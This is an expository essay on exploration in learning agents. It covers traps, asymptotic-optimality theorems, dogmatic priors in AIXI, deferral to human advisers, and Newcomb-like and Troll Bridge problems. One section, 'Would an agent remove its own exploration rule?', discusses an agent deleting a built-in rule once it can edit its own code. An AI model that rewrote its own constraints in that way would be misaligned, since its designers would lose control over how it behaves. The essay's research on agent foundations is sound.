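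An organiser could ease the honest trader's problem by running 1,000 markets at once and announcing that all but one, picked at random, will refund their bets. Honest traders could then use the same money in all of them, but so could manipulators. Dividing payouts by the probability of the random decision would restore the honest trader's expected profit and the manipulator's expected loss. But both kinds of trader would need enough money to cover much larger losses, and Chen and colleagues list large upfront costs among their own scheme's undesirable features.

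## The case for exploring only when the information is worth its price

Density-zero exploration brings the average loss per decision to zero only if the world has no traps, which are actions or states whose harm can never be undone. *Musings on Exploration* gives three examples of actions that no agent should try as an experiment: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. The post argues that endless exploration in a world with traps guarantees a catastrophe, and that an agent should experiment only when it expects to gain by it.

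### The arithmetic of traps

Suppose one of an agent's actions is fatal and always available, and the exploration rule picks it with a probability of 1% at each step. The chance of surviving 500 steps is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. A lower rate only buys time. At 0.01% per step, the agent's chance of survival falls to 0.7% after about 50,000 steps.

A falling rate does not save the agent either. If it takes the fatal action with probability 1/n at each step n, starting from step 2, its chance of surviving to step N is

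(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × ... × (1 − 1/N) = 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The agent has one chance in a thousand of reaching step 1,000. For roughly the first 650 steps its odds are even worse than at a constant 1%, since the early rates are so high. If it waits until step 101 to start exploring, it survives to step N with probability 100/N, which also shrinks to zero.

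If the fatal action is always available, an agent that explores at random has a chance of surviving forever only if its exploration rates add up to a finite total. For example, if it explores with probability 2^-n at each step n, starting from step 2, it survives forever with a probability of about 58%. But ruining every enforcing trader takes infinitely many explorations, which requires an infinite total, so no choice of exploration rates allows both.

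The conflict remains if the fatal action is available only on rare days, such as the powers of two. Under the plain 1/n rule, an agent has a 29% chance of surviving all those days. Garrabrant's repaired rule makes the agent explore infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient program can identify, so its chance of survival is again zero.

None of this shows up in the two-bill game, where each day has its own utility and the agent's actions can't make later days worse. *Musings on Exploration* therefore considers the usual setting for agents built on logical inductors unsuitable for studying exploration.

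### Agents that have to try everything

Every method of exploring fails in some environments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world in which action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second world is the same with the two actions swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in can't find out safely, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

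In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result about reinforcement learners, agents that receive a reward after each action and try to collect as much as they can. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. This standard is lenient, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could in that trap.

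The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity to lose that ability. A person, for example, has it with access to just a pen.

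The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, but the agent tries a certain plan in it only finitely many times.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it would also hold back in the second one and miss that reward.
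4. It would then fall short of the optimum in a computable environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.
5. The agent therefore tries the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, destruction is certain.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a weaker standard that only requires the agent to approach the optimum on average over time. It allows opportunities for self-destruction to continue, as long as they do not remain a substantial share of all steps.

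The theorem covers only agents that are guaranteed to perform well in every computable environment. It need not apply to an agent that rules out some environments from the start. It also need not apply to an agent that explores at a rate of 1/n, which lacks this guarantee because it may never learn about features that appear only on extremely rare steps. The survival calculation still applies to the 1/n agent.

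One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. By not trying, he gave up on asymptotic optimality, which seems wise given the theorem.

### Weighing what an experiment teaches

Value-of-information exploration means trying an action because the information gained is expected to make up for the reward lost by trying it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 decisions left and a familiar action that yields a reward of 0.5 each time. It believes an untried action has a 1% chance of yielding 1 every time and otherwise always yields 0, so a single trial would show which is true.

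- The trial costs 0.49 on average, because the agent gives up 0.5 and expects 0.01 in return.
- If the new action is good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on each of the other 999 decisions. A 1% chance of this is worth about 5.

The trial is well worth making. With only 50 decisions left, the expected gain drops to about 0.25, and the agent should stay with the action it knows. It should also do so if it has 1,000 decisions left but estimates a 2% chance that the new action would destroy it, since the expected loss is then about 10. A forced exploration rule would make the agent try the new action in all three cases.

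An agent that reasons like this may stop experimenting for good. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, and a second action pays nothing until some unknown step, after which it pays 1 forever. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action never pays and a 25% chance that it pays from the start. It spreads the remaining 25% over later starting points. Each reward counts 90% as much as the one before it. On a scale where playing safe forever is worth 0.5, trying the second action immediately is worth

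0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 102/103 sure that the action will never pay, and another attempt is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to the safe action and has no reason to try the second one again. If the second action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could have got from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring in this way, given what happens to agents that never stop.

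In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski argued for value-of-information exploration in logical agents. If there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent with a forced exploration rule would eventually press it. To avoid this, Demski was willing to give up some of the learning guarantees that forced exploration provides. He had no theorem to replace them, but he described what one might look like and said it would need some assumption about traps.

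In the weaker version, the environment contains no traps and the agent is almost certain of this from the start. The stronger version makes no assumption about the agent's initial beliefs. It would show that an agent explores enough whenever it believes that exploring is safe and cares enough about the future. Only a belief in traps could then stop it from learning. Both versions also require the environment to give the agent enough feedback about its utility.

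A guarantee that assumes a world without traps covers only cases where forced exploration would also do no lasting harm. Value-of-information exploration is better than forced exploration mainly in dangerous worlds, where its results depend on how good the agent's beliefs are.

Working out what an experiment is worth is particularly difficult for a logical agent, because it needs some idea of what the untried action might bring, and its conditional expectation for that action may be useless. If an enforcing trader has made it expect nothing from taking the ten-dollar bill, it sees no point in taking the bill to check. Demski's proposal avoids relying on the ratio formula by giving the agent separate beliefs about the actions it does not take.

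### Dogmatic priors

The same kind of failure occurs in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI starts with a prior (an initial set of beliefs) that gives every computable environment some probability, and simpler environments more. It takes the actions with the highest expected total reward, so it explores only when exploring raises that expected total. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

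Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that some priors make AIXI follow a bad policy indefinitely. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell, and they call a prior that assigns such an environment very high probability a dogmatic prior.

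Suppose the agent gives the threatening environment 100 times as much weight as its ordinary beliefs. While it obeys, both make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most 1/101, or slightly less than 0.01, even if the agent's ordinary beliefs predict the maximum reward for it. The agent therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from following the policy.

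In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it keep following a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get half right. The prior can't do this to an agent that considers only its next reward, because a threat about the future doesn't affect that agent's choices.

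*Musings on Exploration* compares this failure to the enforcing trader and admits that exploration steps would fix it. But Leike and Hutter warn about the dangers of exploring in their discussion of BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. BayesExp eventually overcomes any prior of this kind, but it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues show that BayesExp, among other agents, will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

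*Musings on Exploration* gives two reasons not to expect false beliefs in traps to cause much trouble in practice. First, an environment with an extra law of nature that applies to only one action takes longer to describe, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it less weight. Second, the false belief causes trouble only if the agent can't test the threat without taking the action. People can learn from small test explosions and models, for instance, that a full nuclear attack would be disastrous.

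The argument about simplicity depends on which programming language the agent uses to measure description length. Leike and Hutter build their dogmatic priors by choosing a peculiar language in which the threatening environment has a short description. They call such languages unnatural but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

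AIXI treats its own actions as outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes similar agents whose hypotheses cover the whole universe, including the agent itself. These agents predict their own behaviour, which brings them closer to the logical agents in the two-bill problem. They compare actions using probabilities conditional on each one.

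These probabilities are defined without forced exploration, as long as the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. The agent can meet it by adding one hypothesis in which everything, including its own actions, happens at random.

But a conditional probability can be well defined and still be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any choice of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent considers its own policy the best and never sees evidence to the contrary. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes its behaviour and never discovers the mistake.

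They conclude that such agents need robust exploration, and that value-of-information exploration is often too weak to overcome a belief in catastrophe. They point to more active methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. They say that adapting these methods to self-predicting agents is a task for future research. The incapacitation theorem also applies to Thompson sampling, so that method has its own danger.

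Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use forced exploration at a fixed rate. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action, given its own later behavior. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI's hypotheses include the truth, its performance eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of the best possible from its current position. They also add random exploration to Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent, which lets them drop some assumptions they call ad hoc.

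Their theorem requires an exploration rate no higher than

tolerance × (1 − discount factor) / 10

where the discount factor states how much each reward counts compared with the one before it. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can explore on at most one step in a thousand. If it has two actions and one of them is fatal, it takes the fatal one with a probability of at least 0.05% per step at that rate. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is then at most about 0.7%. The theorem still holds after a fatal mistake, because it compares the agent only with others in the same position.

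Kim and Lee show that random exploration is enough for their result, which leaves open whether a safer method would also work. But they cite a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent can meet this standard in every computable environment if the tolerance is below one quarter.

### What counts as a trap

In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Kosoy argued that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B makes each equally likely. An agent that treats these probabilities as facts about chance should simply take A.

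The same uncertainty can also be described as a set of deterministic worlds, where A leads to heaven in some and to hell in others. If the outcomes of the two actions are independent, there is a 15% chance that the agent is in a world where A leads to hell and B leads to heaven. Taking A would then be a permanent mistake that the agent could have avoided if it had known more. The problem now contains a trap, even though the agent's best choice and its beliefs about what each action will bring are the same as before.

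Kosoy concluded that nobody can realistically promise an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap. Kosoy considered it more sensible to aim for an agent that acts optimally according to our own best beliefs.

This supports value-of-information exploration, but Kosoy also pointed out that it can take far too much computation, because an agent that weighs every experiment correctly has to consider everything it might learn and how it would respond. For a finite set of simple environments, a method close to Thompson sampling runs in reasonable time. Kosoy believed, but was not completely sure, that the optimal policy does not. Designers may choose explicit exploration because they cannot compute anything better.

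### Deferring to an adviser

An agent can also learn which actions to avoid from someone who already knows. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can hand some of its decisions to an adviser. The agent holds a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. It proceeds as follows.

1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and finds the best action under it.
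2. It checks whether the adviser might take that action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act and watches what happens.
4. It updates its probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The adviser doesn't have to be good at the task. In a world without traps, even an adviser who acts at random could meet these conditions, and the agent would learn to do much better than the adviser. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's limit on its average loss falls to about a tenth, while the number of decisions it hands to the adviser grows only about tenfold.

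The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and designers must set the algorithm's parameters in advance to suit how far ahead the agent plans. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that can handle any computable environment. It sometimes lets a mentor choose an action, more often when it expects to learn a lot, and it never experiments on its own. The probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

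In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) reports results from a ten-by-ten grid with traps, averaged over 20 runs. Mentee did better than the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. It also outperformed its mentor, which was weak.

Mentee's designers considered letting the mentor veto risky actions, which would interfere less with an agent that is already doing well. But a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes them. An agent that explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions does not depend on the mentor recognising danger.

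*Musings on Exploration* favours deferring to a human early on, and Demski lists human feedback about traps as a more ambitious goal for a theory of learning. Kosoy adds in a comment that deferral can help where earlier evidence can't. An agent's prior may contain simple hypotheses that predict well up to a critical moment and then mislead it, and the agent can hand over the decision at that moment. This works only if the adviser knows what to do, so it offers little help with an experiment whose outcome nobody can foresee.

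### Would an agent remove its own exploration rule?

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that any agent with a rule forcing it to explore will delete the rule once it can change its own code. By AIXI's own estimates, its policy does better than the same policy with random actions mixed in. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore expect the rule to cause needless losses and possible disaster.

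Demski disagreed, replying that an agent would keep the rule if the rule was useful and the agent could recognise this. He compared this rule to the one that makes a proof-searching agent take any action it proves it will not take. Without that rule, such an agent may be unable to reason about its alternatives. The agent can see that what it would do after finding such a proof affects how well it can reason when it finds none, so it has grounds to keep the rule.

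Demski thought the same considerations seemed to apply to exploration, but he acknowledged the comparison might break down. The existing theory of how agents regard changes to their own code relies heavily on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Demski noted that the theorem fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95% probable", so the conclusions could be very different for agents that reason with probabilities.

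Whether the agent can recognise the exploration rule's value depends on its current beliefs. An agent stuck on taking the five-dollar bill expects to get nothing from taking the ten, so it believes that each exploratory choice of the ten costs it five dollars and that it learns nothing in return. If it can edit its code at that point, it will delete the rule that would have corrected its mistake.

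## The objection that exploratory actions differ from deliberate ones

Garrabrant saw a larger problem with exploration than the risk of disaster. Even if an agent survives its experiments, they may measure the wrong thing. The agent wants to know what would happen if it chose an action deliberately, but its experiments show what happens when the exploration rule picks that action, and the two outcomes may differ.

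### Two routes to the same action

Under epsilon-exploration, an agent can take the ten-dollar bill because it expects more utility from it, or because the market assigned that action a probability below ε. The conditional expectation for the 10 does not distinguish these cases. If the agent deliberately takes the 5 almost every day, nearly all its evidence about the 10 comes from days when it was exploring.

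Whether an action is exploratory or deliberate often makes no difference to its payoff, since the ten-dollar bill is worth the same however the agent comes to pick it up. The distinction matters when the payoff depends on something that differs between the two cases. Garrabrant mentions running time as a trivial example, and another is how people judge the action. Someone who learns that a partner broke an agreement only because of a random experiment may forgive the partner, who could then wrongly conclude that breaking agreements has only minor consequences.

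Garrabrant is most worried that exploratory actions are less predictable than deliberate ones. A deliberate choice follows from the agent's beliefs, so anyone with the same beliefs can foresee it, but no efficient trader can reliably foresee an exploratory action. According to *Predictable Exploration*, the big problem with epsilon-exploration is that it shows the agent only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably.

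### A reward for predictably taking the 5

Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, is the best-known decision problem about predictions. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes (two-boxing), because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box (one-boxing), because agents who do so usually find the million.

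Garrabrant built a version with the two bills in which the predictor is the agent's own market. Leaving out a scaling factor, the utility on day n is

U_n = A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)

The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability the market assigned to it taking the $5 bill. It would do best to take the $5 bill reliably, giving up $5 a day for a bonus of nearly $100.

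An agent with epsilon-exploration learns to do the opposite. By the time it compares the bills, the market has already set its price for "the agent takes the 5". The agent can look this number up, so it is a constant, with the same value in both conditional expectations. If q is that price, then

- E(U_n | A_n = 5) = 5 + 100q
- E(U_n | A_n = 10) = 10 + 100q

The 10 looks better by 5, whatever q is. With an exploration rate of 0.01, the payoffs are:

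| | The agent mostly takes the 5 (q = 0.99) | The agent mostly takes the 10 (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the 5 today | 104 | 6 |
| It takes the 10 today | 109 | 11 |

Suppose the agent at first takes the 5 on 99% of days. On the other days it explores by taking the 10, and receives 109 instead of 104 because the market did not predict the exploration and still paid a bonus of 99. The agent learns that the 10 pays more and starts to take it deliberately. The market then learns to predict this, and the bonus falls to 1. From then on the agent receives 11 on ordinary days and 6 when it explores, so the 10 still appears to be the better choice.

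If the agent takes the 5 with probability q and the market predicts this correctly, its average utility is

q × 5 + (1 − q) × 10 + 100q = 10 + 95q

The agent therefore earns 10.95 when it mostly takes the 10, and would earn 104.05 if it mostly took the 5. Exploring less lowers its earnings slightly, because the market then gives the 5 a lower probability. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent would earn 19.50 while still mostly taking the 10.

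No enforcing trader is involved here. The agent has plenty of evidence about both bills, and its conditional expectations are accurate for the days when it collected that evidence. More exploration of the same kind would only confirm them. But the agent never observes a day when it takes the 5 and the market expected it to, unless it was already in the habit of taking the 5.

This result depends on the predictor being unable to foresee exploration. If the predictor always knew the day's action, the agent would get 105 when it explored by taking the 5 and only 10 when it explored by taking the 10, so it would soon prefer the 5. Even slight foresight would be enough, because the 10 is worth only 5 more than the 5, and each percentage point of predicted probability that the agent takes the 5 is worth 1. The agent therefore learns to take the 5 if that probability is, on average, more than five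 percentage points higher on days when it takes the 5 than on days when it takes the 10. The market lacks even this much foresight because it has the same information as the agent, and the agent explores by acting against the market's forecast. One proposed remedy is to make the agent explore early enough in the computation for others to foresee it.

### Defecting against an imitator

The same thing happens when the predictor is another player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

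Garrabrant considers an agent whose opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it by predicting its action and doing the same. The agent ought to cooperate reliably, because the opponent would then reliably cooperate too. In this example, the agent starts out cooperating reliably, with an exploration rate of 0.01, and the opponent cooperates with the probability it assigns to the agent cooperating.

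1. On ordinary days the agent cooperates, the opponent does so 99% of the time, and the agent gets 1.98 on average.
2. When the agent explores, it defects. The opponent did not foresee this and still cooperates 99% of the time, so the agent gets 2.98.
3. The agent concludes that defecting pays and starts to defect deliberately.
4. The opponent learns to expect defection and defects too. The agent now gets 1.02 on ordinary days.
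5. When the agent explores by cooperating, the opponent defects 99% of the time and the agent gets 0.02. Its experiments again favour defection.

The agent's average falls from 1.99 to 1.01. The opponent's behaviour has followed the agent's all along, but with a delay, because the opponent's forecasts took time to adjust. On any single day, the agent finds no connection between its exploratory action and what the opponent does, so it treats the opponent's growing hostility as something it can't influence.

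A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* says that exploration rules cut every link they can between the agent and anything that predicts it. Some of these links are useful, such as a short line of reasoning that lets a partner in a prisoner's dilemma see what the agent will do. Others are harmful in games like matching pennies, where an agent should want to be unpredictable because its opponent wins by guessing its move. The commenter would like an agent to choose which links to keep, but admits that this brings back the original question of how it could learn a link's value without acting unpredictably.

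### Exploration as a randomised trial

Defenders of exploration can reply that it measures what an experiment should. If patients choose their own treatment, those who take a drug may recover more often only because they were healthier to begin with. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so a difference in recovery shows what the drug does. *Musings on Exploration* makes this comparison and treats the ability to run such trials as key to learning which events cause which.

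Exploration does remove some misleading correlations. Soares and Fallenstein's agent would take its best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits, so the agent judged that action to be bad. If such damage occurs on one day in a billion and the agent also explores the best action on 1% of days, only about one in ten million of its trials of that action involves damage, and the action's good results show up clearly.

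In the game with the two bills, exploration shows that taking the 10 adds 5 to the day's utility. A causal decision theorist would accept this as correct, because the market has already made its prediction when the agent acts, and the 10 is worth 5 more whatever that prediction was. On this view, the agent earns so little because the game rewards predictable bad choices, not because its experiments gave a wrong answer.

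The weakness of this reply is that the agent plays every day and its habits determine the predictions. The trial correctly measures the effect of one surprising action, but an agent deciding how to act from now on needs to know the effect of a habit, which has the opposite sign. Its average utility rises by 0.95 for each percentage point increase in how often it takes the 5.

Some defenders of evidential decision theory argue that, in ordinary cases, conditioning on an action gives the same result as intervening to set it. They hold that a causal diagram matters to a decision only through the statistical relationships it implies. If a person's beliefs fit such a diagram, and the person conditions on everything that feeds into the decision as well as on the action, then the action gives no further evidence about its own causes, and the two results match. The difficulty is that nobody can inspect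 all the inputs to their own decisions.

Demski weakened this requirement in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017), where CDT and EDT stand for causal and evidential decision theory. The agent only has to know its own mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action. Both theories use the same diagram of the problem, and the proof assumes that

- the agent gives more than a minimal probability only to actions that have the highest expected utility by its own theory;
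- every action has at least a small probability ε;
- the agent knows which mixed strategy it has selected when it evaluates its actions;
- nothing except that strategy influences which action occurs.

Conditional and causal expectations can differ only if the action is evidence about its causes. Here the agent already knows its strategy, and its action otherwise depends only on chance. From taking the 5, it therefore learns only how the dice fell, not what a predictor foresaw. The two expectations are then equal, so evidential and causal decision theory permit the same strategies. Both recommend two-boxing against a predictor that can't foresee the dice, and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

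Demski concluded from this that an agent that knows itself well has basically one kind of counterfactual available, which handles these problems badly. He proposed leaving them to other methods, including bargaining and updateless reasoning, but later added a note that he had become much less optimistic about the argument. A blackmail problem in which the blackmailer predicts the agent's reply did not fit the framework, even though the difference between causing a disaster and indicating one seemed clear there. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski wrote that the hardest assumption to accept is that nothing else influences the action.

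Other work disputes that a rational agent should want the causal quantity. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money in expectation, then extends it to a series of choices that form a Dutch book, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski claims that he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. These arguments count against an agent that ignores its conditional expectations, but they don't help the exploring agent in Garrabrant's game, where both kinds of expectation favour the 10.

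### What value-learning agents converge to

The agents discussed so far use a logical inductor to predict themselves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem also affects ordinary reinforcement learners, which have no such model of themselves. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the standard theory behind these learners assumes that an agent is decoupled from its environment.

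Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day to find out which works better. Other drivers treat the car the same either way because they don't know the day's style, so careful driving will probably do better in the experiment. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Careful driving then takes much longer than it did in the experiment, and some of its safety benefits disappear.

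To model such cases, Bell and colleagues let rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The policy is the set of probabilities with which it acts. They study value-based agents, which keep a running estimate of the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Their version of Newcomb's problem has these payoffs, where p is the probability that the policy one-boxes:

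- one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, for an average of 10p;
- two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5, for an average of 10p + 5.

Two-boxing is better by 5 under every policy. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is to one-box every time and earn 10.

Their main theorem concerns agents whose probability of taking the action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such an agent's policy does converge, the resulting policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available, given that it follows that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent that had settled on it would sometimes explore by two-boxing, receive 15 instead of 10, and change its behaviour. The only ratifiable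 policy here is to two-box every time, which earns 5.

Exploration makes one-boxing unstable. Without endless exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only a weaker condition, that all the actions an agent continues to take yield equal rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing, meets this condition. An agent that happened to start with one-boxing and stopped exploring early could therefore keep earning 10 per round. This would be luck, since an agent that stopped early could also settle on two-boxing.

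Some agents never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, while Death goes to the city where he expects the agent to be. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, and it earns 5 on average. An agent that explores at a rate of ε never chooses evenly, because it always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε. Suppose it favours Damascus and ε is 0.01. Death is then almost always in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better and the agent eventually switches, after which Death follows. The agent earns about 0.2 per round while it favours either city.

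A softmax agent does better here. It chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with that action's estimated reward, and it gradually becomes less random. Bell and colleagues tested this agent on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 trials for each rate of reducing the randomness, and the agent reliably found the best policy if the rate was slow enough.

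But this does not work in every environment. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax agents almost surely never converge, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowers the reward ten times as much as a win raises it, their simulated agents with fixed exploration cycled between moves, in periods that grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that even the share of rounds in which the agent plays each move never converges.

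If an agent's exploration dies out and the share of rounds on which it takes each action converges, then all actions with a positive limiting share must yield the same reward when the agent takes them all the time. In Newcomb's problem, constant one-boxing yields 10 and constant two-boxing yields 5, so such an agent can't settle into one-boxing on, say, a third of rounds.

This depends on what the predictor predicts. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, it predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues note that such versions are ordinary reinforcement learning problems, because exploratory one-boxing usually earns the large reward. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudorandomly while others work out the probabilities from the systems' source code.

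Another way to avoid the problem is to assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their game, the transparent box always holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability α, always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10α. The agent one-boxes exactly when one-boxing earns more, which is when α is above 0.55.

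However, this agent knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn by exploring. An agent without that knowledge would have to try each policy long enough for others to respond to it. Bell and colleagues suggest learning a function that estimates the reward of any given policy, which in principle avoids the failure, but they leave open how practical this is.

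### Environments that punish exploration

The predictors in these problems respond to what the agent is likely to do, while the troll in the Troll Bridge problem responds to the reason for the agent's action. *Musings on Exploration* discusses a version in which an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing safely. If the agent crosses because its exploration rule fired, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

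Suppose the agent starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing. It deliberately stays put and crosses only when it explores, so every crossing ends in an explosion. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to 0 and stays there. With an exploration rate of 0.01, it earns 0.495 on average. An agent that started with a high estimate would cross deliberately, find that this is safe, and earn 0.995. In the two-bill problem, exploration ruins an enforcing trader that bets against the better action, but on the troll's bridge, a trader that bets that crossing yields 0 wins whenever the agent explores.

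*Musings on Exploration* opposes exploration rules but still rejects this argument against them, because a suitable troll can defeat almost any agent. For example, if an agent explores based on value of information, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent's estimate of the value of learning about crossing exceeds some threshold. The agent may again learn never to cross. A person would also have trouble with a troll that responded to the thought of doing something unusual just to see what happens. Since the troll attacks the ability to run randomised trials, the post concludes that Troll Bridge is probably an unfair environment, where nobody should expect optimal behaviour.

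The post exempted Thompson sampling because it has no separate exploration rule for a troll to detect. A commenter objected that this method still randomises which hypothesis the agent acts on. The post's author then acknowledged that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

Others take environments of this kind more seriously. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well across many of these environments, and propose measuring this ability by testing agents on a set of them. Because such a test averages performance, an agent could fail at the troll's bridge and still score well. Demski, in *My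 Current Take on Counterfactuals*, calls the Troll Bridge problem "real and concerning" because agents that rely on conditional expectations behave foolishly in it.

The charge of unfairness is more convincing against the troll than against the predictors in the earlier examples, because the troll needs to know which line of the agent's code produced the action and treats identical crossings differently. Drivers who cut off a timid car respond to how such cars usually behave, whether or not this one is exploring, as people do with anyone whose habits they know.

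Demski discusses a related dispute about matching pennies against an opponent who sees the agent's move before playing. The agent always gets 0, although the other move would have scored 1. An agent that uses causal expectations can't tell beforehand which move it will make, so it expects 1/2 from each. Even if it could receive 1/4 by refusing to play, it would keep playing for the 1/2 it never gets. Sam Eisenstat tends to call such environments unfair. Demski instead blames the agent's counterfactuals, and proposes that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactual expectations. In this game anyone could correct them by replacing 1/2 with 0. He adds that his principle doesn't constrain expectations about actions the agent never takes.

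Exploration makes the principle apply to every action, but an exploring agent can satisfy it and still do badly. At the troll's bridge, the agent expects 0 from crossing and gets 0 each time it crosses. In Garrabrant's game, it expects 6 from taking the 5 and gets 6. These forecasts are as accurate as possible, yet crossing deliberately would yield 1, and taking the 5 reliably would yield 104.

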